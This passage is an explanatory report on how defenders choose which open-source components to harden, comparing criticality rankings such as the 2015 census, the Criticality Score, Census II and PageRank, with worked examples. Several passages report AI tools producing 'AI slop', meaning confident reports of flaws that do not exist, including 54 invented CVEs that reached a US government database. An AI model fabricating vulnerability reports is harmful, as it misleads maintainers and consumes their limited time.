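# Which open-source software to harden first as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws

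## What is open-source hardening, and why must defenders choose?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse, usually at no charge. Programmers usually build products by adding their own code to existing pieces of open-source software, called components, which handle common jobs such as encrypting a connection or reading an image file. Hardening is any work that makes software harder to attack, such as finding and fixing flaws, rewriting risky code or protecting the way new versions reach users.

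There is far more open-source software than defenders can harden, so they must decide what comes first. Figures from Google (2021) imply that Maven Central, the main public store of components for the Java programming language, held more than 400,000 packages, and Java is one language among many. Few people can repair this code, and AI tools now find flaws faster than those people can fix them.

### Components, dependencies and maintainers

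A program's dependencies are the components it needs. A direct dependency is one that the program uses itself, while a transitive dependency is included because another component needs it. Developers choose their direct dependencies by name but may never learn which transitive ones come with them. GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code, describes one project with 21 direct dependencies and 1,000 in total.

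Here is an invented case, with three products and one flawed component:

```
online shop
└── web framework
    └── template engine
        └── text parser   (flaw)

clinic booking system
└── web framework
    └── template engine
        └── text parser   (flaw)

payroll program
└── report generator
    └── text parser       (flaw)
```

Three separate teams built these products, and none of them chose the text parser. All three products may still be vulnerable to the same attack if text from outsiders reaches the parser.

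Once the parser's developers publish a corrected version, the template engine has to start using it, then the web framework, then the shop. The speed depends partly on how developers specify versions. Java developers commonly name one exact version of each component, so people at several levels may have to update by hand, as Google explains. JavaScript developers often accept a range of versions, so the next build picks up the fix automatically, along with any new bugs in that version. Finally, the shop has to install the new version on the machines its customers use.

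A maintainer is a person with authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. Anyone can propose a correction to the text parser, but only a maintainer can make it part of the official version. Once accepted, the correction is an upstream fix, available to everyone who updates, whereas a company that corrects only its own copy protects only itself. Some maintainers are paid for this work, and many do it in their spare time.

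### How a flaw becomes public

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker could read what should be secret, alter what should stay unchanged, or make the system unavailable. A bug with no such effect should not count as a vulnerability.

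The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program runs the international catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each entry, or CVE record, has its own number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Software companies, open-source projects and national response teams, among others, issue the numbers. A record does not prove that the flaw exists. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog checked 55 CVEs from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them, all of which had reached the US government's official database.

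A GitHub Security Advisory is a notice that a maintainer writes about a flaw in a project hosted on GitHub. It starts as a private draft, where the maintainer and trusted helpers can discuss the problem and test a repair. When the maintainer publishes it, it becomes a public page, often with a CVE number, and GitHub may send alerts to projects that depend on the affected code. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* urges maintainers to name a fixed version before they publish, because otherwise users who get the alert have no safe version to move to.

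Most records and advisories also carry a severity rating, usually a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). NIST, the US standards agency, labels scores up to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. The base score reflects factors such as how easy an attack is and whether it requires the victim to do anything. It leaves out how many systems run the component and whether anyone is attacking them.

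Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the maintainers confirm it and prepare a fix, and the details become public once the fix is ready or after an agreed delay. GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* accepts that a finder may publish anyway if the maintainers do not answer or ask for too long a wait. A private report can therefore give maintainers a deadline they did not ask for.

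### Kinds of hardening

For a sense of how much work there is to choose from, curl is a good project to look at. It is a component for transferring data over networks, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, puts its use at many billions of installations. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists about thirty safeguards that the project has in place. The main kinds of hardening, at curl and elsewhere, are these:

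- Code review and audits, in which people read the code in search of flaws. In an AI audit a model reads, runs or tests it.
- Fuzzing, which means running a program automatically on huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.
- Static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it and flags patterns that often go wrong.
- Tests that run on every change, so that an old flaw does not creep back.
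- Fixing confirmed flaws and publishing the corrected version.
- Isolation, which confines risky code so that a break-in there does not open up the rest of the system.
- Rewriting or removing code, for example by banning error-prone functions or moving to a language that rules out certain mistakes.
- Securing releases. Digital signatures let users check who published a download, and reproducible releases let outsiders check that it matches the source code.
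- Paying for people and equipment, without which little of the rest gets done.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

OpenSSL is a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. On 7 April 2014 the project disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable. The fix added a missing check on the length of a message. The flaw had been in released code for two years before two teams independently found it, less than two weeks apart.

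The news also showed how few people maintained the code. Eleven developers worked on OpenSSL, mostly as volunteers, and the foundation that handled its contracts employed one full-time developer and had received $2,000 in donations the year before, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*. Large technology companies responded by paying for a Core Infrastructure Initiative under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. The initiative funded two key OpenSSL maintainers and made possible the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. By July 2015 it had also made an early attempt to rank projects by need, and the Linux Foundation (2015) announced that the method had identified OpenSSL and other projects the initiative already funded.

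Log4Shell suggests that money for maintainers would not be enough on its own. It was a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that keeps a log of what a program does. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's machines and received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Volunteers maintained Log4j too, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, said that such communities lack the resources for expert audits. But it also found that much had gone right. The finder reported the flaw privately, the project had clear procedures for vetting code, and a fix was out one day after the flaw became public.

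The Log4j flaw was a serious problem because so much software depended on the library. Google counted over 17,000 packages on Maven Central that relied on the flawed code, about 4% of the total, while the median advisory affects less than 0.1%. An earlier count, which also included a part of Log4j that turned out to be unaffected, found the library more than one level down the chain of dependencies in over 80% of cases, and most often five levels down. There was no list of the products that contained it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. Attackers exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, though the board warned that nobody collects authoritative figures.

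Both flaws were found when serious discoveries in major components were still rare. That changed in spring 2026. Until then, maintainers had complained mainly of "AI slop", confident machine-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and Stenberg had closed curl's reward scheme over it early in the year. Then the quality of the reports improved. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," said the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, whom Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, links the change to the release of stronger models to selected defenders, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also reports that OpenSSL's security inbox has gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Slop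 still weighs most on the largest projects, according to a Linux Foundation survey covered in October by *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Maintainers can discard slop, but valid reports take work. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days.

### Three levels of choice

Defenders have to choose which project to work on, which part of its code to examine, and which reported flaws to fix first.

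Defenders usually choose projects by criticality, meaning how much harm would follow if a component failed or an attacker took it over. People generally estimate this from how widely others use the component. Google's *Finding Critical Open Source Projects* (2020) notes that criticality is hard to define, because a component essential to one organisation may not be used at all by another. A hospital and a game studio would need different lists, and a foundation spending money on everyone's behalf would need a different list from either.

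A project's most dangerous flaws can be in code that few people use. Heartbleed was in an extension that Durumeric and colleagues call "largely unused". The extension was still enabled on 60% of the encrypted sites they scanned, and operators could not turn it off without rebuilding the library. Log4Shell came from a convenience feature that an outside contributor had proposed in 2013. An audit of only the core functions of either library would probably have missed the flaw.

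There are now too many known flaws to treat them all as urgent. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives one tally of 100,222 records for 2026 by 13 November, and a slightly lower one that is about twice its own figure for all of 2025. These cover commercial as well as open-source software. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them. Severity scores alone do not show which ones, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) argues that security teams also need to know what attackers are exploiting, which of their own systems are exposed and what a breach would cost the business. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also now tells federal bodies to rank flaws by real-world risk and has dropped its weekly bulletin of new ones, according to *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026). This advice suits organisations that install fixes better than maintainers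 who write them. A flaw newly reported in private usually has no record of attacks, so the maintainer has to judge it from the code.

### Four things to weigh

To set priorities, defenders have to weigh the harm a compromise would do, the chance that serious flaws remain, the ability to fix them, and the speed at which fixes reach users. These factors can favor different projects.

The harm from a flaw depends on what the component handles as well as how many people use it. OpenSSL handles encryption keys, so one flaw there exposed whatever those keys protected. Log4j had no such role, but it ran inside programs that protected sensitive data.

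The chance that serious flaws remain is a separate matter, and popularity is a poor guide to it. Stenberg describes curl as among the most widely scrutinised and audited code in the world. If that is right, another month of searching curl may find fewer serious flaws than a first look at an obscure library five levels down in a dependency tree. But it could still find many, since OpenSSL was well known to specialists and Heartbleed went unnoticed in it for two years.

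Finding a flaw does little for defenders if nobody has time to fix it. In 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer, who would have had to handle any large batch of bug reports. For a project in that state, paying a second maintainer may improve security more than a more thorough search for flaws.

The wait between the release of a fix and its installation is also dangerous, because attackers can read the announcement too. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of Heartbleed attacks before the disclosure in the network traffic they examined, but afterwards they found attempts from almost 700 sources, the first within a day. The 500 most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours. Across the top million, patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable almost two months after the disclosure. Where users update slowly, finding and announcing a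 flaw can leave them worse off for a while. Contacting server operators can shorten the wait. Three weeks after the disclosure, the same researchers notified the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, in two waves so that they could compare those they had contacted with those they had not. Notification raised the rate of patching by 47%.

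## How is a project's criticality measured?

Researchers estimate a project's criticality by counting things such as how many people work on it, how many packages depend on it or how many companies' products contain it, because they can't observe in advance how much harm its failure would do. Rankings can reverse depending on which of these they count.

In the invented case above, suppose that hundreds of people contribute to the web framework, a large Python project. One maintainer looks after the text parser, a small C library that rarely changes. Far more software uses the parser than the framework.

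### The 2015 census

The Core Infrastructure Initiative, the fund that technology companies supported after Heartbleed, had to find out which projects most needed its help. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, devised a scoring system for it. They began with the packages in a basic installation of Debian, a version of Linux, reasoning that most other versions of Linux include them too. Then they added packages that they or others already had doubts about. *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that the published results covered 428 projects. Debian had more than 37,500 packages at the time.

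Each project collected points for signs of neglect or exposure to attack. The Core Infrastructure Initiative's *census project* page gives these rules:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Contributors in the past 12 months | 5 if none, 4 if one to three, 2 if unknown |
| CVE records since 2010 | 3 if four or more, 2 if two or three, 1 if one |
| Network exposure | 2 if directly exposed, 1 if it processes data from a network |
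| Runs with full control of the machine, or controls access to such power | 1 |
| Main programming language | 2 if C or C++ |
| Popularity among Debian users | 2 if in the top 1%, 1 if in the top 5% |
| Website | 1 if there is none |
| Contains only data, not a program | minus 3 |

The maximum score is 16, and the highest any project received was 13. (The original paper gave at most 1 point for popularity.) A project gets points for being written in C or C++ because programmers can easily create vulnerabilities in those languages. CVE records are harder to interpret, since having many may mean that the code is bad or that people have examined it closely. Wheeler and Khakimov used them mainly as evidence that attackers could reach the program.

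Under these rules, the text parser might get 4 points for having a single active contributor, 2 for being written in C, 2 for popularity, 1 for processing data from a network and 1 for a past CVE record, for a total of 10. The web framework, which has plenty of contributors, might get 3 for its CVE records, 2 for direct exposure and 1 for popularity, for a total of 6. The census would rank the parser first, mostly because so few people work on it.

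An early version of the score left out exposure to attack, and some of the projects it ranked highly mattered little for security. Wheeler and Khakimov added their own estimates of exposure after a meeting in London in January 2015. The packages with the highest scores still included `hostname`, a small utility that shows or sets a computer's name. This was partly deliberate, because they preferred a few false alarms to missing a project in need. They therefore gave points for missing data and relied on people to review the results.

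The reviewers drew on what they knew about how each program was used, and marked eight projects as especially concerning. Most were libraries that read compressed files, images or XML documents, which attackers can often supply. The OpenSSF's page for the *Census I Whitepaper* also names xz-utils, a set of compression tools that an attacker later targeted, as one of the "riskiest" packages.

The census measured a package's popularity by the share of Debian users who had installed it, and did not count how many other packages depended on it. Extra points for packages with many dependents were among the changes readers suggested most often. The census also skipped the millions of packages that programmers download through language-specific tools, such as npm for JavaScript. In *Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) Open Source Software Census II Strategy*, Wheeler and Dossett proposed covering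 these next by first identifying the most important projects and then the ones most in need of investment.

### The Criticality Score

In December 2020 Google and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released the Criticality Score. It leaves out past flaws, programming languages and exposure to attack, and it can rate any project on GitHub without human help. The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula by the programmer Rob Pike:

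```
C = (1 / Σ aᵢ) × Σ aᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ) / log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))
```

Sᵢ is the value of one signal, such as the number of contributors. Tᵢ is that signal's threshold and aᵢ is its weight. A project that reaches the threshold gets the full weight, and going beyond it adds nothing. Below the threshold, the logarithms reduce the advantage of very large projects, so growing from 9 contributors to 99 adds as much as growing from 99 to 999. The formula adds up the results for all signals and divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the score a weighted average.

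The OpenSSF repository lists ten default signals. In the table below, a commit is a recorded change to the code, and an issue is a bug report or request on a project's public list.

| Signal | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the project in months | 1 | 120 |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations that contributors belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits per week, averaged over the last year | 1 | 1,000 |
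| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Comments per issue in the last 90 days | 1 | 15 |
| Mentions of the project in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 |

These weights add up to 8.5. With them, the formula exactly reproduces the repository's score of 0.99107 for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers.

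The number of months since the last update has a negative weight because OpenSSF expects people to rely less on projects that nobody maintains. The negative weight also makes the divisor smaller, so a project that had just been updated and reached every other threshold would score 9.5 divided by 8.5, or 1.12. Because of this, the developers later changed the program to keep scores between 0 and 1.

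Only the last signal is meant to measure directly how much other software uses the project. Developers often name a component in a commit message when they switch to a new version of it, so the tool searches GitHub for such mentions. OpenSSF calls this "hack-ish", but it works for C and C++, which have no comparable public record of dependencies. However, Pfeiffer (2021) points out in *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor* that a project with a common name, such as "tasks", picks up unrelated mentions.

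Here is the calculation for the two invented projects:

| Signal | Web framework | Result | Text parser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 72 | 0.89 | 180 | 1.00 |
| Months since the last update | 0 | 0 | 11 | −0.52 |
| Contributors | 1,500 | 1.72 | 9 | 0.54 |
| Organisations | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Commits per week | 80 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Releases | 26 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.11 |
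| Issues closed | 800 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues updated | 1,200 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.08 |
| Comments per issue | 4 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 5,000 | 1.30 | 200,000 | 1.86 |
| Sum | | 7.44 | | 3.62 |
| Score (sum divided by 8.5) | | **0.87** | | **0.43** |

For example, the framework's contributor term is 2 × log(1,501) / log(5,001), or 1.72, and the parser's is 2 × log(10) / log(5,001), or 0.54.

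Having 40 times as many mentions gains the parser only 0.56 in the sum, while it loses 1.18 on contributors alone and trails on seven other signals. If its mentions rose to the threshold of 500,000, its score would rise to just 0.44. If the maintainer corrected one spelling mistake today, that would reset the time since the last update and raise the score to about 0.49, without making the parser any more important.

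A shortage of contributors raised a project's risk score by up to 5 points in the census, but it lowers a project's rating in the Criticality Score. The census was meant to find projects in need, while the Criticality Score is meant to find influential ones. Someone who used the Criticality Score to decide where help should go would tend to pick projects that already have plenty of contributors.

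Naveen, a high-school student who has contributed to the tool, used it to score the components that several OpenSSF projects depend on. The highest score, 0.83385, went to moby, the open-source project behind Docker, a system for packaging programs. The lowest, 0.13531, went to go-dbus, a library for passing messages between programs. Naveen then raised the weight of commit frequency from 1 to 10. Moby stayed first, but its score fell to 0.69588.

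Although moby is a busy project, its score fell when commit activity was given more weight, because the threshold for that signal is 1,000 commits a week. The two scores imply that moby had about 49 commits a week, which earns 57% of the available weight on the logarithmic scale. That was lower than its overall score, so giving the signal more weight lowered the score. Naveen concluded that the tool mainly measures activity, and that a project with a low score may still be critical.

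Version 2 changed the software more than the formula. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of criticality_score*, the developers rewrote it in the Go programming language, added tools for large-scale data collection and moved the scoring into a separate program, so people can try new weights without gathering the data again. The new version can also collect dependency data from deps.dev, a Google service, but the default score still uses Pike's original settings. Release 2.0.4 fixed a bug that made the signals about issues cover 2,160 days instead of 90. Someone had probably confused hours with days, since 90 days is 2,160 hours.

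A separate project with the same name, *Criticality Score* (2024), tries to fill some of the gaps by including code kept outside GitHub and counting how many packages in Debian and other Linux distributions depend on a component. That should help in scoring a component like the text parser. But much of the software that uses open-source components is private, so no search of public code can count it. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledges this limit in its own score. Google suggested that organisations add their internal usage data to produce their own rankings.

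### Scans of real applications

Census II, a 2022 study by the Linux Foundation and Harvard's Laboratory for Innovation Science, examined which open-source components are used in private software. It combined public data on dependencies with data from three software composition analysis firms. These firms scan their customers' programs and list the open-source components in them, so that customers can find outdated or vulnerable ones. Frank Nagle, a co-author, said the census reflected use at thousands of companies, according to Dark Reading's *Hundreds of Open Source Components Could Undermine Security, Census Finds*.

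The basic measure is how often each package turns up. The researchers ranked the top 500 npm packages separately from the top 500 for other languages, including Java and Python. They made four lists for each group, with indirect use either included or excluded and the versions of a package counted either separately or together. Counting versions separately can show, for instance, that many companies still use an old release.

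The text parser's rank depends on whether a list counts indirect use. If scanners examined the three products in the invented case, they would find no direct uses of the parser and three uses in total. They would find two direct uses of the web framework and two in total. The framework would therefore rank first by direct use, and the parser would rank first by total use. Nagle told Dark Reading that even the people who write components often do not know how widely their work has spread.

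The parser's lack of activity would not count against it here, a clear advantage over the Criticality Score. But the scans cover only companies that pay for them, and the count gives an application that runs payroll the same weight as one that displays a lunch menu. OpenSSF also suggests that the results favour older components, because companies may have chosen a program's components years before anyone scanned it. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures, because they come from the scanning firms' own customers. Census II and its successor cover application libraries, so they leave out most of the operating-system packages that the 2015 census examined.

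Census III, which Nagle and three co-authors published in December 2024, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using more than 12 million observations from over 10,000 companies.

### PageRank and reach

Researchers without access to private scans can use the records of package managers, the tools that programmers use to download components. These records list what each package depends on. Together, they form a dependency graph, in which each package is a point and each dependency is an arrow from one package to another.

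The simplest thing to count on such a map is a package's direct dependents. Another measure is its reach, meaning the number of packages that depend on it directly or through others. PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, lies somewhere between the two. Every package starts with a small score of its own and passes most of what it has to the packages it depends on, in equal shares:

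```
PR(p) = (1 − d) + d × Σ PR(q) / L(q)
```

The sum covers every package q that depends directly on p, and L(q) is the number of packages that q depends on. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, reduces influence slightly with each step along the dependency chain.

Suppose that one graph contains all seven programs and components in the invented case. The shop, the clinic system and the payroll program have no dependents, so each scores 0.15. The web framework receives the full contribution of two of them and gets 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15), which is about 0.41. The rest follow in the same way:

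| Component | Direct dependents | PageRank | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web framework | 2 | 0.41 | 2 |
| Template engine | 1 | 0.49 | 3 |
| Report generator | 1 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Text parser | 2 | 0.81 | 6 |

The framework and the parser have the same number of direct dependents, but both of the other measures put the parser well ahead.

PageRank and reach can also differ. If the web framework had ten dependencies instead of one, the template engine would receive only a tenth of the framework's contribution, and the parser's PageRank would fall from 0.81 to 0.54, but its reach would still be 6. Reach seems the better choice for estimating how far harm could spread, because a program with ten dependencies is no safer from a flaw in one of them than a program with only that dependency. Dividing the contribution makes sense for web pages, where a link from a page with thousands of links is a weak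 recommendation.

Pfeiffer's 2021 study combined PageRank with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. It aimed to find projects that are central and short of developers, as OpenSSL was before Heartbleed. Pfeiffer took dependency data for 15 package managers from Libraries.io, a public index of packages, and calculated PageRank for every package. He then estimated truck factors for the leading packages in five of those package managers. He treated the developer who had added the most lines to a file as its owner, and counted the fewest owners who together accounted for at least half of a project's files.

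More than half of the 25 packages that Pfeiffer lists as most central had a truck factor of one. One of these was serde, which Rust programs use to convert data between formats. About 18% of the packages in Rust's package manager depended on it directly, and 65% did so within three steps. The gap was proportionally larger for hamcrest-core, a Java library for writing tests, with 0.5% depending on it directly and 34% within three steps, so a count of direct dependents would have missed almost all the packages that relied on it.

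Across 92 packages, Pfeiffer found almost no relation between the Criticality Score and PageRank. Their rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The score's correlation with truck factor was 0.54, so projects that could better withstand losing developers tended to score as more critical. The highest-scoring project in the sample, at 0.93, was a collection of JavaScript type definitions with a truck factor of 22. Pfeiffer suggested adding a heavily weighted PageRank and the inverse of the truck factor to the formula, but left the exact weights and thresholds for later work.

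The combined method also has problems. Many of the packages with the highest PageRank were tools for testing code, which developers normally leave out of the finished product. A flaw in one is therefore less likely to reach customers, although an attacker who took over the tool could still threaten the developers. Truck factor can also mislead. The popular Python library requests had a truck factor of one because its original author wrote most of its lines of code, even though a group of people now maintains it.

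A more serious limitation is that each graph covers a single package manager. Python programs rely on C libraries such as OpenSSL, but the data did not record dependencies between different languages' packages. Pfeiffer acknowledges that the method therefore could not identify OpenSSL as critical. It might miss the text parser, a C library that a Python framework depends on, for the same reason.

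*Small World with High Risks* (Markus Zimmermann, Cristian-Alexandru Staicu and colleagues, 2019) used reach to study npm, defining it for maintainers as well as packages. A maintainer's reach is the set of all packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on anything that person maintains. If one person maintained both the template engine and the report generator, that person's reach would be four packages: the shop, the clinic system, the payroll program and the web framework. Neither component reaches that many alone. The measure shows how much damage an attacker could do by stealing one person's password.

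Following the same arrows in the other direction shows how many packages and people someone has to trust when they install a program. Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Some popular packages could affect more than 100,000 others, and 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000.

These are counts of what could be affected, since a program may include a package but never run the part that contains a flaw. Reach also gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a bank's payment library and, like Pfeiffer's graphs, misses private software.

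### Lists that people compile

Because each measure misses something different, an OpenSSF working group consulted several and let people make the final choice. The resulting list, *Set of Critical Open Source Projects* (2023), has about 150 entries.

According to Montazery, Mendoza and Edelsohn, the group first gathered candidates from many sources, including the Criticality Score, Census II and a list of projects that the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a nonprofit, had recommended for audits. The group also considered major programming languages, tools for securing software releases, projects that had suffered widely reported attacks, and suggestions from the public. Members then discussed the candidates and decided on each one by consensus.

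The group counted a high Criticality Score in a project's favour but did not penalise a low or missing one, because the score favours very active projects and projects outside GitHub have no score. The group also considered how exposed a component usually is. A web server normally faces the internet directly, while data from outsiders may pass through several layers of other software before it reaches a basic library. For common types of software, such as databases, the group included only the most widely used projects.

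This process can identify a project like the text parser as critical, but only if someone in the group has heard of it. The set includes zlib, libpng and libjpeg, three of the eight projects that most worried Wheeler and Khakimov in 2015, but not xz-utils. The group says that a project may be missing because nobody considered it, and that its choices lean towards software for internet servers. Medical, financial and embedded systems, such as the computers inside cars and appliances, received less attention.

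The set is in alphabetical order. The group says that ranking the projects would have been even harder and was unnecessary for its purposes. It also warns that the set is not a list of projects in trouble. A funder who can pay for ten audits would therefore need another method to choose among the 150.

The closest thing to a newer edition is the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which determines what appears on LFX Insights, the foundation's website for project data. As of January 2026, the index included every project the foundation hosts, plus outside projects chosen by Criticality Score. The foundation planned to extend it gradually to the 10,000 projects with the highest scores. The website also shows individual scores, but in its worked example of the calculation, the foundation mistakenly divides by 9.5 when the listed weights add up to 8.5, so a sample project gets 0.841 instead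 of 0.941.

People still edit the index, but the edits the foundation describes mostly remove entries, such as documentation and duplicate copies of code. An outside project still needs a high Criticality Score to be included, so the index could easily include the web framework but miss the text parser.

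## Do criticality rankings show where hardening prevents most harm?

Criticality rankings can separate the few components that much software relies on from the many that almost no software relies on. But there is little evidence that a component's position near the top shows how much harm hardening it would prevent, and different rankings put different components near the top.

### Why nobody can check a ranking against harm

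Testing a ranking properly would require knowing how much harm each piece of hardening work prevented, which would mean counting attacks that never happened. If an audit removes a flaw from the text parser in the invented case, nobody can tell whether an attacker would have found it, or how much harm a break-in at the clinic would have done. Records of real attacks are also poor, as the Log4Shell inquiry warned.

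Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, built a score for how far developers can trust a component. They could not set the weights statistically because they had no reliable record of which components had deserved trust, so they asked ten software developers which factors mattered most. They compared the resulting scores with OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates projects from 0 to 10 on their security practices, and found a correlation of about 0.4. That correlation does not show that either score predicts harm.

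The obvious substitute is a component's record of known flaws, but that record depends partly on where people have looked. Ruohonen and Ramadan (2025), in *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*, examined 381,993 packages for the programming language PHP and found that only 777, or 0.2%, had ever had a reported vulnerability. These were generally more popular than the rest. Ruohonen and Ramadan doubt that the other 381,216 are free of security problems, and suggest that popular code gets more reviews and audits. Some funders and scanning projects also use popularity to choose what to examine, so the record may become more skewed toward popular code over time. A ranking based on popularity would do well against this record partly because popularity influenced which flaws were found.

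The record of reported vulnerabilities can even make good practice look harmful. Albrecht and Reitmann cite a study in which each additional point on a project's Scorecard rating was associated with about half an additional reported vulnerability. The study's explanation was that projects with better practices are more popular and so attract more scrutiny.

### Two lists with little in common

Without a measure of harm, researchers can at least check whether different rankings agree. *Apples and apples?* (Plate, 2022) compared the Criticality Score, which mostly reflects GitHub activity, with Census II, which counts components in companies' software. Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, could calculate Criticality Scores for 1,342 of the 1,833 packages in Census II. The scores averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest was 0.02.

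Plate also looked for the Census II projects among the 200 highest-scoring projects in each programming language. The full report, *State of Dependency Management*, gives the overlap for two languages:

| Language | Projects in Census II | Also in the top 200 by Criticality Score | Share of Census II projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 169 | 20 | 12% |
| JavaScript | 576 | 20 | 3% |

This disagreement arises partly because a busy JavaScript project may never publish a package on npm, so it can score highly even if no other programs include it. Census II also leans towards older components and, as Plate notes, public data on dependents do not cover private software.

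The comparison cannot show which list is better. Census II probably measures real use better, since it draws on 500,000 observations of software in production, according to the Linux Foundation's *A Summary of Census II*. But a count of uses doesn't show whether a component still has serious flaws, or what an attacker could do by exploiting them.

### A small test against known flaws

*Hidden Amplifiers* (Podder, Gonzalez Arellano and Ray, 2026) tested rankings on the narrower question of which parts of a program's dependencies to examine first. It ranked individual functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in three ways.

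The code-only ranking gives a function a high score if it is complex, connects many other functions in its package, can set off a lot of other code and changes often. The second ranking uses only the number of packages that depend on the function's package, directly or indirectly. The third combines the two:

```
combined score = code score × log₁₀(dependents + 1)
```

In one example, a function with a code score of 8.33, in a package with 63,898 dependents, gets a combined score of 40.0. Another function, with a code score of 3.93 in a package with 261,831 dependents, gets 21.3. The second package has about four times as many dependents, but its multiplier is only 13% higher because the multiplier is logarithmic. The combined ranking therefore depends mostly on the code score.

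For the test, the researchers took ten packages that each had a known flaw somewhere among their dependencies. They counted a highly ranked function as a hit if it belonged to a dependency with a known flaw. These are the shares of hits:

| Ranking | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Combined | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Dependents only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

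The first column covers 30 functions, three from each of ten packages, so its figures amount to 15, 13 and 6 hits. Podder and colleagues warn that the results show only feasibility and that the sample is too small to generalise from. They still prefer the combined score because it puts functions from different packages on a single scale, but they have not yet tested whether this helps people find flaws.

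The test also puts ranking by number of dependents at a disadvantage. All the functions in a package have the same number of dependents, so they tie, and one package may take all three top places. There is also no obvious reason why the number of dependents, which indicates how far harm could spread, should show where the flaws are.

Half the top functions were hits, but any function in the same package as the flawed one counted as a hit. When the researchers counted only the flawed functions themselves, the share in the top five was 0.029, or about one in 35. An auditor who followed the ranking might therefore miss the flawed function even after choosing the right package.

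The "hidden amplifiers" of the title are packages with fewer than 50 functions and more than 50,000 dependents. Twelve of the 50 packages in the wider study qualified, including one with 23 lines of code and almost 1.2 million dependents. Podder and colleagues argue that existing tools overlook such packages until someone reports a flaw. Their evidence is a small package called ms, which had a flaw in 2017 and would have ranked highly under their method beforehand. This is one case chosen with hindsight, and they do not report how many similar packages would have been false alarms. Reading 23 lines of code also takes only minutes, so for packages that small, defenders may gain more from protecting the maintainer's account than from searching for flaws.

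### A model of support for Python packages

Funders choose whole projects rather than functions. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) tried to identify which packages on PyPI, Python's public package repository, would make the most difference if their maintenance improved or lapsed. Their data, from February 2026, covered 718,750 packages and about 2 million dependencies.

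They measured maintenance with one part of OpenSSF's Scorecard, the "Maintained" check, which gives 0 to 10 points for activity in the last 90 days. The impact of a package is then:

```
impact = change in Maintained score × (direct and indirect dependents + 1)
```

The 1 stands for the package itself. Every package's score rises to 10 in the improvement scenario and falls to 0 in the decline scenario. The researchers then calculated each package's share of the total impact.

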